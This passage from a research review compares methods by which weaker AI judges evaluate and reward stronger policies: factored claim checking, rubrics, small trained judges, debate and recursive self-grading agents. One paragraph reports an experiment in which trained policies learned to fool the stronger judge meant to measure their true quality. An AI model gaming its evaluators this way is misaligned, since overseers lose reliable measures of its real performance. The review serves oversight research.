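Some evidence suggests that splitting helps weak judges most. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) had models look for subtle errors in summaries of documents. (Stuhlmüller had also worked on Ought's experiments.) ChatGPT was right 71.2% of the time when it checked each claim in a separate call, and 63.3% when it listed and checked all the claims in a single call. The stronger GPT-4 gained almost nothing, scoring 76.2% with separate checks and 75.5% when it reasoned about the summary as a whole.

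The method multiplies the claims' probabilities together, which assumes that errors are independent, and it doesn't check how the claims fit together. It also needs the source document. People can find even small questions hard to judge. George and Stuhlmüller gave academic claims to non-expert contractors, who agreed on which were unsupported only 38% of the time.

Gunjal and colleagues found a similar pattern in training. Rubrics improved the trained policy with every judge tested, but most with the weakest, a 7-billion-parameter model. With that judge, the policy's score rose by 0.047, nearly to the level it reached with larger judges. The policy was about the same size as this judge, so the result is relevant to weak supervision. But stronger models had written the rubrics, and the judge again gave one overall score instead of separate verdicts.

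A much smaller judge can work if a stronger one is used to train it. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed SRaR, used a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its written verdicts on science criteria scored only 0.443 on a 0-to-1 measure of agreement with GPT-4o. The score rose to 0.835 when the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the model's internal activity instead.

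Using this classifier as the reward raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Using an ordinary 8-billion-parameter judge raised it to 0.594, and the judging took 10.7 times as long. The small model evidently contained useful information about whether an answer met a criterion. But the classifier learned to extract that information by training on GPT-4o's labels, so a strong model still provided the supervision at an earlier stage.

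*QUBRIC* (2026) likewise found that a 32-billion-parameter judge trained a policy about as well as a 235-billion-parameter one or Claude Sonnet 4.6. It concludes that a judge's reliability in applying a given rubric matters more than its general ability. This is encouraging for weak judges, as long as someone else can write a good rubric. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes an experiment in which policies trained by reasoning judges learned to fool the stronger judge meant to measure their true quality. A test of weak supervision would need an outside check that is harder for the policy to fool, such as expert graders or problems with known answers.

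None of these experiments trains a strong policy on the separate verdicts of a weaker judge that has no help from a stronger model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) directly studies this difference in ability, but it uses debate, in which models argue for competing answers in front of a judge. It finds that a weaker judge gives better reward labels after a debate. It also cites a study of four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised model became stronger, although debate did best.

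Some systems divide the work as well as the evaluation, and their splits go deeper. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a single policy can hand part of a task to a copy of itself, which can then hand a smaller part to another copy. The policy writes a rubric for each part before it sees the result, so it can't adjust the criteria to suit what the copy produced. It also earns a reward for writing rubrics that agree with verified outcomes.

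This has the depth and the chosen questions that claim rewards lack. However, the policy grades its own copies, and the training environment scores the overall task, whereas factored evaluation is meant for tasks that have no such score. The trained policy also learns to delegate, which makes it slower than a model that answers in one pass.
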